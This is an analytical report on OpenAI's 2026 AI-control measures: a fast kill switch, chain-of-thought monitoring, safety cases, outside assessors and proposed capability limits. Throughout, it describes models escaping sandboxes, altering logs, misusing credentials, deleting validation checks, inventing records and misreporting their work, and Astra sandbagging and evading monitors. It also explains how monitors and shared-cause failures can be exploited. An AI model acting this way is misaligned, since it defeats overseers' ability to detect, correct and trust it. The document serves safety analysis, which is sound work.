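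Control Room is also designed to "fail closed". If the service breaks down or someone switches it off, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this already applied to frontier research and would soon apply to OpenAI's other research. An attacker therefore gains nothing by shutting the service down. However, an ordinary fault can stop research across the company, which could tempt people to work around the system. OpenAI continuously checks for engines started without Control Room or with the connection disabled.

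### What the 35 seconds leave out

The 35-second limit starts when Control Room receives the order to stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that OpenAI has not specified how long it takes to get from detecting a problem to giving that order. In September, a stop order given as soon as the human review began would have ended the model's output within about 19 minutes of the escape. Control Room would have fixed the failed automatic stop, but it could not have resolved the confusion about whether to stop the run.

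The delay exists because the engines store permissions temporarily instead of requesting a new one each time, which helps the system handle a huge number of requests. If 1,000 agents in one job each made a tool call every ten seconds, they could make about 3,500 more calls before the job lost access. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Cutting off the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research process may keep running after it loses permission, although it can't get any more model output. A program an agent launched earlier could therefore keep copying or deleting files. To contain the damage, staff would also need to close network connections and stop those programs.

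CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or figures for how often the system has stopped a job and how many of those stops followed a false alert. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI argues that the infrastructure it uses to serve customers is already more centralised and lets staff withdraw a model quickly, but it hasn't said how long a withdrawal takes.

### Astra reveals less in its reasoning

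Stopping a job quickly is useful only if the monitors detect that something is wrong, and that depends partly on what the agent writes. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes less incriminating reasoning and has more control over what its chain of thought contains. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes evade the internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

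These tests mainly measure the model's ability to hide, since OpenAI was pushing it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of steganography, which here means hiding reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

That conclusion fits Google DeepMind's argument that models have to reason in writing to complete difficult tasks. But as models improve, a task has to be harder before they need written reasoning. A sabotage task that requires pages of reasoning from one model may require only a few lines from its successor, leaving a monitor less to read.

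Undetected sandbagging also weakens any classification that depends on a low score, such as Astra's rating below High in AI self-improvement. It doesn't weaken the Critical rating in cybersecurity, because Astra built working attacks.

The problem continued with a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger argues that OpenAI seems to have no plan to fix the decline, and that this kind of monitoring has lost or will soon lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions. The evidence supports relying less on the chain of thought, but it doesn't yet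 show that monitoring has become useless, especially for long tasks that leave many traces outside the model's reasoning.

### Why the monitors don't affect rewards

Lowering a model's reward in training when its chain of thought shows misbehavior can lead the model to stop misbehaving, or to continue and stop writing about it. OpenAI observed the second result in earlier research, in which agents kept exploiting flaws in the reward and wrote reasoning that hid it.

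OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* explains that reading a model's reasoning works only if training puts no pressure on what the model writes there. OpenAI therefore keeps the monitors' judgements about that reasoning away from the graders that score the model's work in RL. If a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data. The monitors also run separately from training, so a run does not have to wait for investigations to finish.

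Under this policy, if an agent cheats on a task and the grader gives it full marks, training may encourage the agent to cheat again, even though the monitor detected the cheating. OpenAI can fix the task or improve the grader so that it detects the cheating from the agent's actions. Until it does, OpenAI accepts some reinforcement of bad behaviour so that it can still see that behaviour.

The separation between monitoring and training is also incomplete, because OpenAI uses trends in the monitors' flags when deciding whether to change a training run. If it kept changing runs until the flags disappeared, it would be selecting models that don't set off the monitors, even though no single reward had depended on them. Some of those models might behave better, but others might only be better at hiding misconduct. OpenAI writes, in discussing scheming, that visible misconduct may disappear because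 the model has learned to conceal it.

OpenAI needs the flags to find dangerous behaviour, so it can't avoid this problem by ignoring them. But it can keep some monitors and tests out of these decisions and use them only to check whether the improvement is real.

### Monitoring what customers' agents do

OpenAI also monitors agents that work for its customers. When it released Astra, it announced misalignment monitoring for all external use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost" (OpenAI). The external system resembles the internal one but does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where automatic intervention is available, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what happened. Businesses can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

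This protects customers' privacy and, like the trajectory monitor of July, leaves the decision with the user. It works well when the agent is about to harm the user, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep, but less well when the harm falls on someone else. The victim in July was Hugging Face, and a user in a similar situation might care more about finishing the task than about an unfamiliar company's servers. Users can also cause the problem themselves, as when Astra changed a safety check at its user's request.

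Technical and contractual limits leave some gaps. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors requests that use tools through one of its APIs but not another. This coverage seems narrower than the September promise to cover all external use of Astra with tools, unless customers can't use Astra with tools through the second API.

OpenAI also honors agreements with some customers not to retain their data, which may limit how much context the monitor has. In the example of the shared drive, a monitor given only the change to the nightly clearance could not detect that the folder contained the last copy of the contracts. Keeping a longer record would improve monitoring, but it would also create a store of private information that someone could misuse or steal.

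OpenAI faces a similar choice when it compares models by having them continue customers' past conversations, as it did with its employees' coding tasks. It first removes identifying details, and it argues that the method covers a wider range of realistic work than tests written from scratch.

### False alarms outside the laboratory

False alarms are harder to manage in products because products have so many users. Suppose that one session in 10,000 involves a real attempt to exceed the agent's authority, and that the monitor catches every attempt. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless sessions, there are about ten false alarms for every real one. A product with a million sessions a day would have about 1,000 unnecessary interruptions daily.

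The effect of an interruption depends on where it happens. Checking a paused action in ChatGPT or Codex may take only a minute, but a business using the API may discover in the morning that its overnight job stopped before finishing. OpenAI expected to interrupt some legitimate work, such as defensive cybersecurity and long agent runs, which are among the main uses for a model like Astra.

Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more harmful actions through. OpenAI's longer-term goal is to train models so well that these safeguards are never triggered. But if Astra's successors also reveal less in their reasoning, OpenAI will need other evidence to tell whether an absence of alerts means the model is behaving well.

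## September to December 2026: the safety case and who checks it

On 28 September, eight days after a research model reached the internet from inside OpenAI's offline environment, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

OpenAI admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation. Training makes this harder because each update changes the model, so a safety case based on one checkpoint may no longer describe the model a few days later.

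### What OpenAI wants in place before a run continues

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defence, according to The Indian Express. Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, using AI agents to clean the data and people to check it. Developers should also adjust the graders so that a model loses reward for attacking its test environment. The graders must not see the chain of thought, so they can penalise only cheating that shows in the model's actions or results.

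OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set limits above which further work must stop. If the limit had been 5%, for example, OpenAI would have had to make its simulated coding tasks more convincing before relying on them, because Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of them. One weakness of the rule is that a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

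To test containment, developers should attack their own sandboxes, the systems that host them and every service a model could touch during training, including the stored copy of the web. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs as the attackers. These test the barriers better than older models do because their skills are closer to those of the model being contained. They are also more dangerous, so OpenAI requires a safety analysis for this testing.

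The monitors should catch most misaligned actions, even if they also raise some false alarms. An urgent alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm. Developers should keep transcripts in write-once storage, so that agents can't alter them as some did in July.

A safety case should include investigations of incidents, because an incident is evidence against one of the case's claims. If OpenAI's staff had been working from a safety case when they resumed testing in early July, they would have had to explain why its claims about the agents' behaviour still held.

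Later findings can also change how serious an incident looks. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that an agent's access to a public chatbot during training led to a leak of users' images. If this was the escape of 20 September, the agent's use of the gap was more harmful than it first appeared.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI would be far ahead of existing practice if it fully implemented the guidelines, but he doubted that even this would be enough. The guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment, which OpenAI addressed in November.

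### Four layers across three stages

In August, OpenAI described three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security measures. On 18 November, it described four layers. Alignment makes a model less likely to attempt harm, and sandboxing limits what the model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop particular actions, and monitoring alerts people or systems that can intervene.

OpenAI relies on these layers to different degrees as a model moves from research to use by its staff and then by customers. The table combines OpenAI's account with details from the Chinese technology site IThome.

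| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure | Alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' computers and other systems, depending on the product | Alignment and system-level controls |

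During internal deployment, the safeguards concentrate on attempts to get around restrictions, steal data or send sensitive information to unapproved destinations. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a model can be suitable for research but unsuitable for release. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. A sandbox can limit the damage from such behaviour, but a customer's computer may offer much less protection. OpenAI still hoped to train future models from the same base model.

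The changing balance creates a problem for the safety case because OpenAI collects much of its evidence about alignment while the model is in a sandbox, but relies on that evidence most after the model leaves. A case for the research stage can also rest on the claim that the model has no live internet access. Once staff let the model browse, OpenAI needs a new argument for everything that depended on that claim.

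### A safety case for a coding agent

In an invented example, a company plans to sell a coding agent that can browse the web and download software, and expects customers to run two million sessions a year. The top-level claim of its safety case is that the agent will cause, on average, fewer than one serious intrusion a year into systems the user has no right to enter. The claim covers one version of the model, with a fixed set of tools and the monitor switched on.

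| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an intrusion in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions | Realistic test sessions and records of internal use | A higher rate in real use, or signs that the model behaves differently in tests |
| Isolation stops 90% of attempts | Attacks on the sandbox and network by the company's strongest models | A supporting service that passes requests to an unapproved address |
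| Blocking safeguards stop 90% of attempts | Tests with known attacks and with long series of harmless-looking actions | A way to get the same result through permitted actions |
| Monitoring stops 90% of attempts in time | Planted attacks, with drills that measure how quickly the session stops | An attack that finishes before the pause, or one that the monitor can't recognise |
| The three safeguards rarely fail for the same reason | Attacks on all three at once, and a review of shared logins and software | One login or software fault that disables all three |

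The first sub-claim concerns the model's propensity. If the company runs 30,000 independent test sessions and sees no attempted intrusion, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 10,000. That still allows up to about 200 attempts a year among two million sessions, so the company can't base its top claim on alignment alone.

Even 30,000 sessions may miss a failure that occurs only under unusual conditions. In December, OpenAI described auditor agents that change a model's task and surroundings, then adapt the next attempt to its response. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. Some models tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, or invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety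 cases. An audit can show that a failure is possible, but the company in the example would still need ordinary sessions to estimate how often it happens.

The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. OpenAI found in one study that models that reasoned a lot about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less reliable for estimating how often any one model would misbehave.

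### Why safeguards need to fail independently

Each of the three safeguards in the example fails to stop 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. With 200 attempts a year, the company should then expect 0.2 successful intrusions a year, or one every five years, so its top claim holds.

Now suppose that in 2% of attempts a shared cause disables all three safeguards, for example because the agent has found an administrator's login. In the other 98%, the safeguards fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is now:

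0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02098, or about 2.1%

The company should expect about four intrusions a year, and its top claim is false. Adding a fourth safeguard with a 10% failure rate would only reduce the chance of total failure to about 2.0% if the same login disabled it too. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce the chance of total failure to about 1.1%.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each would fail in 11.8% of tests, including those affected by the shared cause. Multiplying the three failure rates gives about 0.16%, less than a tenth of the true rate of total failure. The company would need to attack the whole system, with about 142 independent attacks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one total failure.

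Several safeguards could realistically fail from the same cause. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool while attacking the systems that the tool helped protect. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. This could help defences keep pace with attackers. But if the agent, its monitor and the model that tests the sandbox were all trained in similar ways, they may have the same blind spots.

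Companies can also have the same weakness if they use the same outside tester. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to an earlier ITPro report that incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted from misconfigurations that came from the testing company Irregular. A developer that hires an outside tester therefore needs to include the tester's systems in its own safety case.

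### What safety engineers object to

The example supports one of the main arguments Buhl and colleagues made for safety cases in 2024, that writing out the full reasoning helps developers and outsiders find mistakes in a risk assessment. A company could report three safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts if it only had to file test results, but to justify "fewer than one intrusion a year" it must also explain why those safeguards won't fail together.

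Buhl and colleagues also value the flexibility of safety cases, which let a developer choose methods that suit its system and change them as the technology develops. They suggest that safety cases could make broad rules more meaningful. For example, a developer that promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk would also explain why its safeguards are enough for a particular model.

They acknowledged that the methods were still early and that nobody knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. Developers and regulators also lacked the staff and procedures to review safety cases properly. Two years later, OpenAI faces all three problems. It has a Critical model in use and hasn't finished the framework for its own safety cases.

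Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, are more critical. They want AI developers to use safety cases, but think much of the AI research has borrowed the term without enough of the method. In established industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service, but research on frontier AI has concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model.

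They compare AI with aerospace. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. They also test the engine, for instance against bird strikes, but testing is only one part of the argument that it is safe. A developer that only tests a finished AI model and finds no dangerous behaviour can say much less about why the model is safe.

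Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that offers evidence that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. If a model fails every test of an attack, for example, the developer still has to argue that the tests cover the relevant attacks and that the model performed as well as it could. Without this argument, the safety case may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

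OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by requiring an argument during training. The definition the UK's AISI uses also covers both training and deployment. But Feakins and colleagues object to splitting an argument into a separate case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only RL, and its later process reviews a model stage by stage.

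Astra's less revealing chain of thought shows how this could leave a gap. Feakins and colleagues argue that if a new architecture might improve performance but make reasoning harder to read, managers should consider that problem before developing it. If a review finds the problem shortly before deployment, the developer can add monitors or restrict access, but may have to retrain the model to remove the cause.

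They also question whether an organisation's culture matters mainly for the safety of weaker AI systems. People understand more capable systems less well, so those systems may need more careful organisations. The July breach supports this view, because staff let the test continue after a security tool had detected suspicious activity. A safety case that described only the tool would have left out that decision.

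The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection. He thinks safety cases can distort judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That is good practice, but it doesn't remove the incentive that worries Greenblatt. A team that needs a favourable conclusion before it can start work will be tempted to look harder for supporting evidence than for contrary evidence. Asking a separate group to try to defeat each claim would help.

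The amount of paperwork may make such checks difficult. OpenAI now requires every research job that uses agents to link to an approved safety case (Raj). When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, it estimated that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. OpenAI can hardly write a new document of that length for every experiment, so many jobs presumably share a case or rely on a short one. A researcher could then attach an approved case to an experiment that differs in an important way from those the case was written for, and an automatic check would confirm only that the approval exists.

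### How Anthropic's Risk Reports differ

In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic wanted a clear argument for safety that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though it thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible. By 2025 its policy also called for an "affirmative case" about misalignment, as *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

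Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, don't have to conclude that everything is acceptable. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, after its August report raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment.

An unfavourable risk estimate doesn't automatically stop work at Anthropic, which makes it easier for the company to publish bad news. An OpenAI team that can't run an experiment without an approved safety case has more reason to persuade itself that the experiment is safe. However, OpenAI's rule can prevent a dangerous run from starting, whereas Anthropic needs a separate decision to act on what a Risk Report finds. Developers would do better to combine the two approaches by publishing an estimate of risk and setting a rule for what happens when it rises.

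Anthropic also plans to explain part of its training process in its Risk Reports. It says it will check a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses after a model's initial training for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. This is closer to the evidence about design decisions that Feakins and colleagues want, because it concerns how the company made the model. But the check targets conflicts that Claude itself can detect, so it may miss problems that also affect Claude's own judgement.

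### The internal reviewers

In established industries, a developer usually prepares a safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker then uses it. OpenAI keeps most of this process inside the company. According to its November account, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model's protections are enough, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee those decisions. This wording leaves open which decisions go to either body.

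Paul Christiano, who sits on that committee, is unusually outspoken about the dangers. He gave three public lectures, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Speaking for himself, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will be more careful, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies, and that developers should probably slow down now.

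Christiano's argument bears on the claim that an agent won't attempt harm. He thinks current training produces models that seek high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes makes it cleverer, and he doesn't think the proposed remedies are reliable yet. A reviewer with these views is unlikely to accept good test scores as proof of alignment. But he is one member of a committee that is part of OpenAI's own governance.

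Other developers have similar arrangements. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to send high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence (*All the lab's AI safety plans*). Kumari found in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

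### Four outside assessors

In September, Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of assessments. Apollo Research and METR had tested its models before. Transluce and Goodfire study the behaviour and inner workings of AI models.

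| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest RL run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find faults and problems with alignment |

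ITPro reports that, depending on the task, assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and speak to the staff responsible. This access lets them learn much more than an outside tester can by sending questions to a finished model. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases.

Apollo's terms are the clearest, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will assess four claims:

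- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

If Apollo finds that a model can hide its reasoning, Apollo will also have to give less weight to a clean record of internal use.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter. If an employee told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal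 and explain how that limited its findings.

These terms protect Apollo from having to publish a misleadingly favourable report, but readers may still be unable to check the evidence. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less access than Altman had promised, because they don't have the same general access as employees. OpenAI described the work as an early phase and promised longer arrangements later.

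The assessment may also be too slow to keep up with OpenAI's releases. If Apollo began as soon as it signed, its four-month assessment would end in mid-March 2027. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace it could replace a model several times before the assessment finished. The reports will be most useful if they evaluate OpenAI's methods as well as its current models. OpenAI presents the assessments as a source of public information, so it still decides whether to train or release a model.

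### Voluntary promises, audits and a lawsuit

OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's September article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored an auditor would break a public promise without breaking the law.

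Illinois has an audit law. A legal duty to be audited is harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment when the findings are inconvenient, but its value depends on what auditors can see and what happens when they find a serious fault. An auditor who checks only that a safety case exists could miss the shared cause in the coding agent example.

California's lawsuit may bring another kind of scrutiny. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro also quotes his allegation that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." The state still has to prove these claims. The number of incidents doesn't show how serious they were, since the 80 could include both major breaches and small violations that caused no damage.

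A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that it would never have published. If safety cases become evidence in court, developers will have more reason to make sure their claims are true, but also more reason to let lawyers soften the wording, which could make safety cases less useful to engineers. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report specific results, such as the share of planted attacks that a monitor caught.

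### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

One developer's safety case does not stop a competitor from accepting a weaker one. OpenAI had addressed this in September by asking the United States to lead work on international technical standards for measuring capabilities, overseeing automated AI research and reporting incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* noted that the standards would not automatically require licences or government approval for new models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to form a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

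Altman and Brockman's proposal, published on 30 November, goes further because it would limit capability itself. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. According to the Turkish news outlet A News, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. They say society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

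The limits would rest partly on perplexity. To measure it, a developer has a model read a passage one token at a time and give a probability to each possible next token. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a developer would reach a capability threshold when its model's perplexity fell to an agreed level.

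The measure is attractive because it gives a single number and improves gradually, so developers could see a threshold coming. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is also hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. If two models give a sentence the same probability, about one in a million (1/2²⁰), but the first divides it into 10 tokens and the second into 20, their perplexities are 4 and 2. The second model appears much better, although both predicted the sentence equally well.

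Companies could solve this problem by measuring prediction per character and testing every model on the same text, provided none of the models had seen it in training. A harder problem, which Pachocki also acknowledges, is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could use such techniques to make an agent much more capable while its perplexity stayed above the threshold, so OpenAI's plan to use other tests alongside perplexity is essential.

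OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time to encourage a common measure, which thezvi called an excellent sign. But InfoCom reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties can't yet confirm them. An agreed limit would need an independent body to run the test, or at least inspect the model and the code.

OpenAI wants the safeguards required for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. For the same reason, the rule would be hard to meet from the start. In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki had already called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring that they must make before passing each threshold.

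Developers would have to agree on how to measure monitorability as carefully as they measure perplexity. A company could report a high detection rate by planting easy attacks, or by accepting so many false alarms that the monitor would be useless. A shared test would need to specify the attacks, including some that are kept secret from developers, along with the acceptable false alarm rate and the time allowed for a response.

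OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might play. It said that its September pause had weakened its competitive position, and that it had decided on the pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incidents. Both companies slowed down without a common rule for when to do so or when to resume.

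A few hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of frontier AI development. OpenAI's proposal doesn't explain how to bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, which legislation could do. But the measurement problem would remain, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on capability unless it can test a model without relying on the developer's own figures.
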